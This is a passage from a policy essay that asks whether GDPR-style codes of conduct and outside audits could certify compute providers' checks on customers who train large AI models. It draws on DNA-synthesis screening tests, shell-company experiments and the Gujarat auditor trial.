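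There seem to be no published figures on complaints or suspensions. The register shows no suspended services, and a limited search found no published decision against a member, although the EDPB expects monitoring bodies to publish their decisions on complaints. There may have been none to publish. Companies choose which services to declare and naturally choose ones they expect to pass, and SCOPE Europe can have problems fixed before a service is listed. Customers may also complain directly to a data protection authority, which can impose a fine. But weak monitoring would also result in no suspensions or published decisions. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many applications SCOPE Europe refused, how many complaints it received and how often it made a company change something.

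Departures are equally hard to interpret. Deutsche Telekom has described itself as a signatory, and its cloud business has published a verification report, but the November 2026 register lists no service under Telekom's name. The company may have let the declaration lapse to save money, reorganised the service, or listed it under another name. A company can also be a member of EU Cloud CoC without having a service that adheres to the code. Only six of the identifiers ending in 001 to 016 are still in the register. Some of the missing ones may belong to services that left, and others to applications that were never published or were merged into a later declaration.

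A service can stay on the register after its renewal date. The database company PingCAP was due for renewal on 27 August 2026 and was still listed at least 76 days later, with the note "Renewal in progress". That may be a sensible way to treat a cooperating company, and the register shows the delay, but a customer who saw only the mark on PingCAP's website would not know that renewal was overdue.

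### Supporters and critics

Supporters value the codes because they make a general law specific. The GDPR requires processors to take "appropriate" measures, and a code can spell out what that means for a cloud service, so that each customer does not have to work it out alone. The EDPB also expects codes to reduce differences between countries and make compliance cheaper for small companies. Kroes praised the EU Cloud code as the first regulator-approved tool that covers all types of cloud service.

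Ulmer goes further in *EU Cloud Code of Conduct is another milestone*, associating the code with Europe's "digital sovereignty", meaning complete control over data and over who may see it. Ulmer was Deutsche Telekom's chief privacy officer until February 2026. The code can't ensure that much control, because it regulates how a provider handles customers' data but not which country's laws the provider must obey. It is open to providers from anywhere, and its register includes Alibaba Cloud and several American companies that have to obey their own governments' demands for data.

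Medzini describes both codes of conduct and certification as "enhanced self-regulation", in which companies regulate themselves through private intermediaries while a public authority keeps the power to step in. The authority saves time because it can supervise a few monitoring bodies and certifiers instead of thousands of companies. But an intermediary may neglect its oversight or come to serve the industry it is meant to check, and the authority might not find out for years.

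Medzini is also concerned about cost. Under the GDPR, an accredited body "may" monitor a code, but the EDPB reads this as a requirement for private companies. An association of small businesses then has to finance a monitoring body with detailed procedures, which could use up the savings the code was meant to bring. Yet a code without a monitoring body would be hard to distinguish from Safe Harbor, so the EDPB's stricter reading seems justified, at least for large companies that can easily afford it.

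For certification, Medzini warns against too much supervision. An authority can intervene when it accredits a certifier, when a company gets or renews its certificate, and when it investigates a possible violation. If it used its full powers at every stage, companies and certifiers might decide that certification was not worth the risk. Medzini advises authorities to act mainly through the intermediaries. That advice depends on authorities knowing how well the intermediaries work, which they could not learn from the public record of the EU Cloud code. They do have more information than the public, because a monitoring body must report to them the action it takes against members.

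Take-up of codes and certification remains modest, even according to their supporters. At an event for the EU Cloud code's fifth anniversary, a panel that included the chair of the EDPB and a Microsoft executive discussed international data transfers. One of the main conclusions, according to EU Cloud CoC (2026), was that the GDPR already contains valuable tools that companies underuse, including codes and certification.

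## What differs between certifying data processing and certifying customer checks

Under the GDPR, a hospital that stores patient records with a cloud company must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees, so it has a reason to ask for evidence. A code of conduct gives the cloud company a fairly cheap way to provide it. Customers of compute providers have no similar reason to ask for strict identity checks, and no general law requires them. In other ways certification suits compute better, because a provider has few very large customers and already measures what they use.

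### Customers with little to gain

If a cloud company loses patient records, the hospital has to explain the loss to its patients and perhaps to a regulator, so it wants the protection that a data protection code promises. A customer check examines the customer, so an AI developer has to hand over its ownership chart and its directors' passport numbers, wait for an answer and risk being refused. The check offers an honest developer no benefit beyond access to the compute it already wanted.

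Honest developers may also have good reasons for secrecy. The provider may sell a competing model, and it could use the size and date of an order to estimate when the developer will train its next model. Foreign customers may worry that the provider's government will get their files. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work when told to. They think this distrust could make providers less competitive if their countries adopt oversight schemes.

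The provider also has a financial reason to be lenient when it checks customers. At $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, a customer that wants 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would pay about $175 million to $245 million. By contrast, a cloud company that is careless with personal data saves only what it would have spent on protecting that data, and it may lose customers who find out.

This weakens the case for a mark that providers adopt one by one, since the strictest would lose orders to the others. A data protection code can start with a few members, because each gains a selling point whether or not its rivals join. A compute code would need most of the companies that can host a large training run to join at about the same time, so that they could not compete for orders by asking customers fewer questions.

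### People who never learn of the failure

When a company loses personal data, the GDPR usually requires it to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Those people can ask to see what data the company has on them, complain to the regulator and claim compensation.

A missed customer check has no such group of known victims. Suppose a shell company rents chips and trains a model, which someone else uses two years later to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients have no contract with the compute provider and have probably never heard of it. Investigators may not know which model the attacker used, let alone who trained it or where. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records partly so that investigators can trace such an incident to a developer and work out who was responsible. The records would help only if the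 provider kept them long after the customer had left and the customer had given its real name.

The public also has no obvious representative when an industry writes its own rules. According to Medzini, an association that drafts a GDPR code should, when feasible, consult the people whose data the code covers. A compute code could reserve seats on its governing board for safety researchers and consumer organisations, but someone other than the providers would have to choose these members.

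Most complaints would probably come from customers that a provider had refused or delayed. A customer that was wrongly approved has no reason to complain, so a monitoring body that judged its members by complaints would encourage them to be lenient. Rival providers are a better source, because a provider that has refused a suspicious customer may notice it buying elsewhere. The provider's own employees are better still, because they know which checks they skipped.

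Egan and Heim ask how even a regulator would discover that a provider had failed to check a customer. They suggest spot checks, searches of the dark web for people reselling large amounts of compute, and rewards for whistleblowers. Banking provides a model for these rewards. In December 2022, Congress increased the rewards for people who report money laundering. An industry body could do much of this, and could forbid its members to punish employees who report violations. But an employee fired anyway would have a weaker claim under an industry code than under a whistleblower law.

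A monitoring body that waited for complaints would therefore be of little use. This weakens the case for copying the GDPR codes closely and strengthens the case for routine outside examinations, without which a missed check would probably stay hidden.

### Why a good average is not enough

A data protection auditor can learn a lot from a sample. If a company mishandles 2% of a million records, an auditor who examines 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one bad record (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If a compute provider has 40 customers above the threshold and one is a front for a blacklisted company, the provider could report that 97.5% of its large customers were legitimate. An auditor who examines ten of the 40 files at random has only a 25% chance of picking the front company's file, and might still be fooled by it.

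A single mistake in checking customers could do more harm than all the correct checks do good, if the customer used rented chips to build a model that helped people make biological weapons. The mistake would matter less if the customer trained a harmless model, or one no better than those anyone can download. Egan and Heim concede that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, so perfect checks above the threshold would not prevent every serious harm. Data protection failures can also be disastrous, such as the theft of a database with millions of records, but the damage tends to grow with the number of people affected, so a code that steadily reduces ordinary errors does real good.

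In a compute scheme, the assessor should therefore examine the file of every customer above the threshold rather than a sample. This is practical with 40 customers, though it would be impossible with a million data records. Even then, a certificate would cover only the provider's procedures. That is less reassuring for customer checks than for data processing, where an occasional failure is easier to tolerate.

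### A narrower legal base

The GDPR imposes general duties on almost every organisation that handles personal data, and a code sets out how one industry can meet them. Regulators can enforce those duties whether or not a company has joined a code.

Compute providers have some legal duties concerning their customers' conduct. Heim and colleagues mention laws on child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. None of these laws requires a provider to find out who is training a large model. The US rule of November 2026 comes closest. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its purpose is to stop the use of data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, which has little to do with most American developers.

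Other US laws would not easily fill the gap. Heim and colleagues explain that the government's economic emergency powers reach only foreign persons and require the president to keep a national emergency in force. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies to assess an industry, but does not provide for continuous verification. Egan and Heim expected that a scheme would need additional authority to cover companies that train models on their own chips.

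A compute code would thus have to create most of the duties it certified. A member that broke the code would often have broken no law, so no regulator could fine it. The focus on national security also makes cooperation harder, because export-control officials may have intelligence about a customer that they cannot share with a private monitoring body, especially one with foreign members.

A compute code's weak legal base is a strong reason not to expect it to match the results of the GDPR codes. But industry certification would add more where the law requires so little, and certifiers do not always need to wait for a law. The European Privacy Seal (EuroPriSe) began in 2007, when European data protection law had no formal provision for certification. According to Medzini, three data protection authorities made up a third of the consortium behind it, with support from the European Commission.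 Independent experts evaluated an IT product or service, a separate certification body checked their report, and successful applicants received a seal for two years. A German regional authority ran EuroPriSe from 2009 until 2013, when the scheme became a private enterprise.

EuroPriSe could base its criteria on the duties in the existing directive. A compute scheme would have much less law to build on, but officials could lend it credibility, as they did for EuroPriSe, by taking part before they had any formal role.

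### Providers that own part of their customers

Under the GDPR, a monitoring body must have no conflict of interest with the companies it monitors. In compute, the provider may also have a conflict of interest with the customer it is supposed to check. In 2024, Heim and colleagues pointed to Microsoft's close ties with OpenAI and to Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The stakes may have changed since, but ownership records that Microsoft collected from OpenAI at that point would have listed Microsoft as an owner.

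The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and the cloud providers that invest in them in January 2024. A year later, its staff reported that the deals required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. A provider that suspended one of these developers would therefore lose revenue and damage its own investment.

Heim and colleagues think a compute provider and its customer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. This conflict of interest affects the identity check less than the provider's later decisions, such as whether to count all the compute, question a change of use, report a suspicion or close an account.

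When Google or Meta trains a model on its own chips, there is no outside customer. The GDPR applies both to companies that use personal data for their own purposes and to those that handle it for others. Heim and colleagues want rules on compute to do the same, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its use internal.

A compute standard could treat a provider's own AI division as a customer. The division would request compute in writing and state its purpose, and staff elsewhere in the company would approve the request and measure the use. But both groups would answer to the same chief executive, who wants the model finished. Heim and colleagues compare this arrangement to corporations that run their own banks, and suggest special prudential rules, whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by a regulator. They also raise the possibility of using antitrust law to limit the partnerships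 with the strongest incentives for collusion.

These conflicts probably weaken the case for industry certification more than any other difference. These companies control much of the world's AI compute and would be the most important members of any code. The monitoring body would therefore depend on their fees while examining their dealings with companies they have invested in. For affiliated customers and in-house projects, a credible scheme would have the outside assessor do the checks itself instead of reviewing the provider's work.

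Independent developers might also find an outside assessor attractive, because a developer that rents compute from a competitor could show its most sensitive documents to the assessor and let the provider see only the conclusion.

### When vetting conflicts with data protection

A provider certified for both data protection and customer checks could face conflicting demands from the two assessors. Much of the information about a large customer raises little difficulty because, as Heim and colleagues note, the GDPR protects people rather than companies. A company's chip-hours are not normally personal data, but its ownership records are, because the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* and similar rules define a beneficial owner as an individual.

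The provider decides for itself to collect customer verification records, so under the GDPR it is the controller of those records, even if it is only a processor of the customer's training data. The EU Cloud code covers only a provider's work as a processor, so a provider could belong to it and still be careless with its customers' passport numbers.

A controller also needs a legal basis for collecting personal data. European banks can rely on the money-laundering laws that require them to identify owners, and a compute provider can make a similar argument when it screens customers against EU sanctions lists. An American export rule does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, which recognises only those in EU or member-state law. For most other checks, the provider would probably have to show a legitimate interest that the person's privacy did not outweigh, and the person could object.

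That argument seems strong for the owners of a few companies that each want to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, but it is much weaker for small customers. Heim and colleagues report that critics of the 2024 US proposal, which covered foreign customers of every size, objected to its effect on privacy, doubted it would stop cyberattacks and feared it would make American providers less competitive.

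The GDPR could also cause trouble later. Investigators would like the provider to keep its files for years, but the provider must delete personal data it no longer needs. An owner can normally ask for a copy of the data about them, and might discover that the provider suspects them of being a front. The law forbids banks to warn a customer about a suspicious-activity report, but a compute provider would need some other exemption to withhold this information. The GDPR also restricts private companies' use of criminal records, which an intelligence report on an owner might well include.

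The two kinds of certification also conflict over access to the customer's data. A processor may handle personal data only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. Training data taken from the web nearly always includes personal data, so a provider that read it to check the customer's stated purpose would breach both the GDPR and its contract. According to Heim and colleagues, providers' internal audits typically record which employee looked at customer data, when, and with what authorisation. An assessor of customer checks might be tempted to treat an unauthorised look as diligence, though a data protection assessor would treat it as a violation.

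Power and network readings avoid most of this problem, although Heim and colleagues warn that some technical data could reveal details of what the customer is processing. They want providers to state in their terms of service what data they collect and how they store and use it. A certification standard should go further and forbid providers from inspecting customers' code and data as part of the checks, even if that leaves the customer's stated purpose unconfirmed.

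Data protection law may provide a way to settle the rest. Article 40 of the GDPR allows an industry code to specify which legitimate interests justify the use of personal data in a particular context. European providers could write a code for verification files alone and submit it to a data protection authority. The code would limit what providers collect, who can see it and when they must delete it. Approval would reassure both the providers and the people whose data they hold, but it would not show that the checks worked, and it could take a long time, as it did for the EU Cloud code. The option still favours industry action, because a provider that designed its own files would carry the legal risk alone.

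### What makes compute easier

Checking a small number of large customers should cost far less than checking everyone who opens a bank account. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expected the burden on compute providers to be low, because their threshold would have covered only a handful of models at the time.

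That advantage would shrink under the much lower limit in the US rule. A scheme to help chip sellers comply with that rule would require checks on the owners of many more customers, and might no longer be cheap.

The number of places to inspect is also manageable. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, only a minority of which held AI chips. The industry has grown a lot since then, but there are still far fewer of these data centres than organisations subject to the GDPR, which number in the millions.

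An assessor of data protection has to judge whether a company's measures are "appropriate", whereas an assessor of compute use can count chip-hours. Two assessors with the same allocation logs should arrive at the same number, even if they disagree about utilisation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves companies covered by the US rule from the rest. If an operator did this, the assessor would know that those companies could use no more compute than the separate cluster contained.

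Assessors may also find useful figures outside the provider's logs. Heim and colleagues note that the EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity to report their energy use and data traffic. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a facility with 50 of them would already have to report. If a provider reported using far more energy than its customer records could explain, the assessor would have reason to look for a customer missing from those records.

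Bills are especially good evidence, because the provider does not want to undercharge and the customer does not want to overpay. But in-house training may produce no bill, and a provider that has invested in a customer may care less about charging it correctly. Bills are therefore missing or weaker as evidence where the conflict of interest is greatest.

Frontier training also requires chips that only a few companies supply, whereas anyone with an ordinary computer can process personal data. A chip seller can therefore demand proof of customer checks from a provider that would never have joined a code voluntarily, and the US rule already gives sellers a reason to do so. Heim and colleagues discuss going further by making a country's access to the best chips depend on its oversight of compute. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United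 States and its allies kept their lead in chips.

These advantages are good reasons to certify how a provider counts compute and whether its customer list is complete. They help much less with establishing who owns a customer, which remains about as hard for a provider as it is for a bank.

### Which GDPR features carry over

| GDPR feature | Does it carry over? | In a scheme for customer checks |
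|---|---|---|
| A public register that names each approved service | Unchanged | The register names the data centres and services that the assessor examined |
| Complaints from anyone, including competitors | Unchanged | A provider can report that a customer it refused is buying elsewhere |
| Warnings, suspension and exclusion by the monitoring body | Unchanged | Members accept these measures by contract |
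| Accreditation of the monitoring or certification body | Needs change | No regulator has this task, so a national accreditation body would have to take it on |
| Consultation with the people affected | Needs change | Independent board members represent the public |
| Assessment by sampling | Needs change | The assessor examines every customer above the threshold |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for the monitoring body | Needs change | The rules also cover providers' stakes in their customers |
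| Coverage of a company's own use | Needs change | The company's AI division has to apply for compute as a customer would |
| Certificates that last up to three years | Needs change | The provider reports new large customers and changes of ownership in between |
| General legal duties that a code explains | No equivalent | The code creates most of the duties itself |
| A regulator in every country that can investigate and fine any company | No equivalent | Export-control agencies cover only some chips and some customers |
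| Individual rights and notice of a breach | No equivalent | Outside examinations and whistleblowers have to reveal failures |
| Legal recognition of adherence | No equivalent | A chip seller may accept the certificate as evidence, but the US rule gives it no formal standing |

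## How a monitoring body could test a provider's checks

A monitoring body can ask a provider about its customer checks, read its written procedures, inspect its customer files, compare those files with its billing records and chips, or send someone to apply for compute under false pretences. The table lists these methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Access the body needs |
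|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | What the provider claims to do | False or overconfident answers | Answers to a questionnaire |
| Document review | Whether the written procedures are adequate | Whether staff follow them | Policies, training records, interviews |
| Sampling of customer files | How often staff skip a step | Rare defects, good forgeries, customers without a file | The files, including owners' identity documents |
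| Reconciliation with bills and chips | Whether any customers or compute are missing from the files | A customer using the same false name everywhere | Bills, allocation logs, chip inventory, the data centre itself |
| Test applications | How staff treat a suspicious customer | The largest orders, and changes after the contract | The provider's consent in advance and a believable false customer |

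### Self-assessment and document review

Self-assessment costs little and puts the provider's claims on record, which makes it easier to penalise a false one later. US biosecurity policy relied on it in 2024 for companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders and customers to stop people from buying the makings of a dangerous virus. Under a White House framework published that September, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that declared they met its screening standard. Officials never settled on a method for checking the declarations, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey's *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). Independent testers later found that some companies that claimed to screen did not do it well enough, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an IFP guide by staff of Sentinel Bio, which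 funds work on DNA screening.

Document review makes up much of ordinary cloud auditing. Many of the steps in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) are to examine a policy or determine whether a process exists, though for some controls the auditor also interviews staff and inspects samples of their work. SCOPE Europe's assessments under the EU Cloud code also start from documents that the provider supplies. A reviewer of customer checks would want to know what size of order triggers them, which documents staff must collect and who can overrule a refusal. A provider with no procedure for finding a customer's parent company probably does not find parent companies reliably, but a good written procedure is only weak evidence that staff follow it when they are busy.

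In 2021 Marcus Pleyer, then president of the Financial Action Task Force, complained that most supervisors and compliance officers in banking took a "tick-box approach", checking that forms were filled in correctly without looking at the real risks. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) quote the remark in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, which compares the rules in different countries with what firms there did. The strictness of a country's rules explained only about 17% of the variation in firms' compliance.

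### Sampling customer files

In a file audit, the auditor chooses customers and checks that each customer's file contains an ownership chart, dated search results and the other evidence the standard requires. The auditor should choose the customers from the billing system, because a list prepared by the compliance team might leave out difficult cases.

Suppose a provider has 200 files and five have a serious defect, such as an unidentified owner. The auditor draws 20 at random. The chance that the first is sound is 195/200, the chance that the second is also sound is 194/199, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives a 59% chance that all 20 files are sound, so the auditor will more likely than not find none of the defective files.

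| Files examined, out of 200 | Chance of missing all five defective files | Chance of missing the defective file if there is only one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 90% |
| 60 | 16% | 70% |
| 90 | 5% | 55% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% |

If only one of the 200 files is defective, the auditor would need to read 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so it makes sense to read them all.

Sampling works much better for measuring carelessness. If 12 of 60 sampled files have no ownership chart, the provider's procedure is failing, whatever the other 140 contain. The auditor should still check the file of every customer large enough to train a frontier model, because a single bad one could do serious harm. Checking 40 such files at two days each would take one auditor 80 working days, a small expense for a provider that might earn over $100 million from one of these customers.

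For smaller customers, the auditor could check a random sample and every case that carries a particular risk, such as resellers, customers whose use has grown quickly, and orders that a manager approved after a warning. Without the random sample, a provider that knew which cases the auditor would choose could tidy up only those.

AI may soon weaken the cost argument for checking only a sample of the small customers. IFP's guide cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on DNA buyers cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. Those checks covered things like publications, affiliations and sanctions lists, and tracing a company's owners through several countries is harder. Still, an auditor could use AI to search all 200 files for missing or contradictory evidence and have people review the difficult ones.

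Even a complete review finds only defects that show up in the file. Findley and colleagues noted in 2022 that Britain's company registry, which did not require proof, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A provider could have searched that registry correctly and filed the false entry. The auditor therefore needs to repeat some searches using other sources and contact some of the named owners directly, as a financial auditor writes to a company's bank to confirm its balance.

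### Matching the files to bills and chips

A file audit cannot find a customer who has no file, so the auditor looks for one by starting with the chips and working back to the customers. In every hour, each chip should have been in use by a customer with a file, in use by the provider's own staff, idle, or under repair.

A data centre with 20,000 H100s, for example, could supply 43.2 million chip-hours over a 90-day quarter. If bills account for 34 million, the provider's own projects for 2 million, and idle time and repairs for 4 million, then 3.2 million are missing. That is only 7% of the total, but it equals 1,480 chips running all quarter, almost twice the limit in the US rule of November 2026. The gap might come from a bookkeeping error or an unrecorded customer, and the provider would have to explain it.

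A dishonest provider could record the missing hours as idle time. The auditor can check this against power readings, since an idle chip draws far less electricity than a busy one. The provider could also leave chips off its inventory, so the auditor should get delivery records from the supplier and compare a sample of serial numbers with the machines in the building.

Heim and colleagues proposed spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. A monitoring body could also divide its checks by risk, with a monthly reconciliation for sites that host frontier training and an annual one elsewhere.

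Reconciliation can confirm that a company called Northern Weather Research used 5,000 chips and paid for them, but it can't reveal whether the company is a front, because the totals would match either way.

### What happened when researchers posed as customers

The best evidence on test applications comes from tests of firms that set up companies for a fee. International standards require these firms, like banks, to establish who their customers are. For *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the firms' compliance by posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially.

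The first round, in 2010 and 2011, covered almost 3,800 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent their emails through proxy servers to make them appear to come from Europe and East Asia. They approached each firm twice, at least three months apart to avoid detection, and randomly varied the customer's nationality and the emails' wording. Some customers came from rich countries with little corruption, while others worked in government procurement in a corrupt country or for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. In each email, they asked what forming a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

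Of 7,146 approaches, 2,781 received a reply. In 22% of the replies, the firm was willing to form the company without any identification. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the experiment, puts the share that failed to ask for proper identification at 48%, which includes firms that accepted an uncertified copy of a passport. On average, someone who wanted an untraceable company would have had to approach about 11 firms. The average was more than 25 in offshore centres, despite their reputation for laxity, and about ten in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

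The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries had tightened their rules.

| Response to the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm asked for certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm asked for uncertified documents | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm asked for no identity documents | 8.7% | 10% |

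The two groups of firms were not the same, so the apparent decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

Firms also paid little attention to risk. In the sample outside the United States, the customer from the corrupt country received an offer without identity checks 8.9% of the time, about as often as the harmless customer (8.7%). The supposed charity worker received one 5.4% of the time. Telling firms about the international standard made no significant difference. In the United States, mentioning that the tax authority enforced disclosure reduced the rate of offers without identity checks from 11.1% to 7.6%. This is mildly discouraging for a purely private code, which no such authority would enforce.

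In a later experiment, researchers formed real shell companies and used them to test banks. They sent over 15,000 emails to roughly 5,000 banks, according to PoliSciData's *Global Experiment*. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that the banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, and that the amount of business on offer made no difference either. The researchers suggest that banks may simply follow habits and standard procedures. If compute providers do the same, greed may not be the main reason that bad customers get through, at least for modest orders. But an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars gets personal attention from senior staff, who may well care about the money.

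These experiments measured only replies to emails, so a firm that asked for nothing at first might have required a passport before completing the sale. Firms that did not reply are also hard to classify, because some may have been cautious and others uninterested. A test of compute providers should therefore continue at least until the provider offers a contract.

### Test orders for DNA

The DNA-synthesis industry is a closer parallel because its leading companies wrote their own rules. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. Earlier that year, two of the five had proposed a cheaper method that left out human review, but withdrew it after critics said it was weaker than what many companies already did.

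Under the consortium's protocol, members compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens, and an expert reviews any match. Members also check customers' names against official lists, ask buyers of regulated sequences how they will use them, and keep records for eight years. Since 2024, members have also agreed not to sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers unless the resellers identify the final users. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a company that screens its orders, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system" and warns that a provider that skips the checks may win the order.

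Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported a test of these checks in May 2024. According to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024), they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies under FBI oversight, and 36 shipped them. Quillette (2026) reports that the 36 included 12 of the consortium's 13 members, and that only one company asked for proof of biosafety approval.

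The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The objection is partly persuasive, because selling to a respected university does not show that a company would sell to a stranger, and none of the fragments was identical to a regulated pathogen's sequence. The members may therefore have followed a protocol that was too weak. That would still be useful for a monitoring body to know, but the remedy would be to change the standard rather than penalize the provider. A compute test should use a customer that a careful provider ought to refuse, and the monitoring body should write down in advance which responses would count as a failure.

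Later tests tried to avoid some of these problems. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* for 2024 and 2025, with several kinds of customer and sequence. It consulted providers and law enforcement on the design and promised an anonymised report. IFP's guide, whose writers helped with one unpublished EBRC study and reviewed two others, says these confirmed that screening across the industry was inadequate. Outsiders cannot check that judgment, but the secrecy is sensible because criminals could use a published list of weak companies to choose a supplier. The same risk applies to compute, so a monitoring body could publish results for the industry as a whole and name a provider only after it had had time to fix the fault.

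As of early December 2026, the United States has no general law requiring DNA companies to screen. The Trump administration rescinded the 2024 framework in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within months, but Epstein and colleagues could find none as of June 2026. A new policy had appeared by 23 November, when Newsroom America listed a report on it. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy covers federally funded science, and only Congress can extend coverage to other buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would do this by having the Commerce Department require companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

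Other governments are moving in the same direction. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025, Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) notes that the industry itself supports binding requirements in the United States. She expects that conditions on access to the American market could lead foreign companies to screen too, and recommends building up independent screening companies.

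### A test customer for compute

A provider negotiates its largest contracts over weeks, with people it can meet and references it can call. An invented company asking for $200 million of compute would convince nobody, so test applications suit orders of hundreds or a few thousand chips. For the largest customers, the monitoring body has to rely on reading every file.

The body could form a real company, as the researchers did for the bank experiment, so that nobody has to forge incorporation papers. It could give the company a hidden parent in a country covered by the US rule, or a stated purpose that made no sense for the number of chips. The test would end if the provider offered a contract without noticing the problem. The company should withdraw before using any chips, because a completed sale might break the export rules. The body should also tell the authorities about the test beforehand,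 in case the provider reports the customer.

To see whether the provider also notices a change of use, a harmless test company could actually rent chips, say it was running a chatbot, and then train a model. At $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, 800 H100s would cost $48,000 to $67,000 a day.

Passing a few tests proves little about a single provider. A provider that wrongly accepts a tenth of suspicious applicants has a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row. Four tests at each of 30 providers would give 120 results, enough for a useful estimate of how the industry is doing overall. Even a single failure can be informative, because the monitoring body has the provider's emails and can see which check its staff left out.

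Test applications involve deceiving people at work, and some will object to that. Findley and colleagues defend the practice on the grounds that it serves the public and holds powerful organisations to account. The objection is easier to answer in an industry scheme, because each provider would agree to unannounced tests when it joined.

### Who pays the auditor

All of these methods depend on an auditor willing to report bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies what happens when an auditor's income depends on the company it audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator.

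A plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking them. This happened despite safeguards that were strong on paper: auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

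The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half kept the old system, and a random half got a new one with four parts:

- The trial assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- A technical agency repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
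- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, and average pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change in behaviour seems to have come from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

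The trial introduced the four parts together, so it cannot establish how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. A monitoring body that wanted similar results should copy all four. Accreditation and rotation alone would be a poor substitute, since Gujarat already had versions of both.

For compute, members could pay into a common fund in proportion to the chips they rent out. OpenAI and Anthropic used the equivalent of 2.9 million H100s in December 2025, and a levy of a hundredth of a cent per chip-hour on that much compute would raise about $2.5 million a year. The monitoring body would assign the auditors, and a second auditor would repeat a fifth of the file reviews. If an auditor approved five bad files, there would be a 67% chance that the second auditor would review at least one of them.

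A common fund removes each provider's power over its own auditor, but the providers would still control the money collectively. A few very large providers could cut the budget after an unwelcome report, or threaten to leave. Fixing the levy for several years at a time would help, as would giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board that sets it.

The comparison with Gujarat has two weak points. The regulator there could close plants or cut off their water and electricity, and the plants probably cleaned up because they expected it to receive honest reports. A private monitoring body could make auditors more truthful but have much less influence on providers. Also, a second visitor can measure pollution again, whereas two honest auditors can read the same file and both fail to see that an owner is a front. Test applications partly solve the second problem, because the monitoring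 body invented the customer and knows the right answer.

### Working under customer confidentiality

An auditor of customer checks has to read verification files and allocation logs, which customers want kept private, but does not need to see any model, code or training data. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get high-level figures on request, while detailed records would stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case required them.

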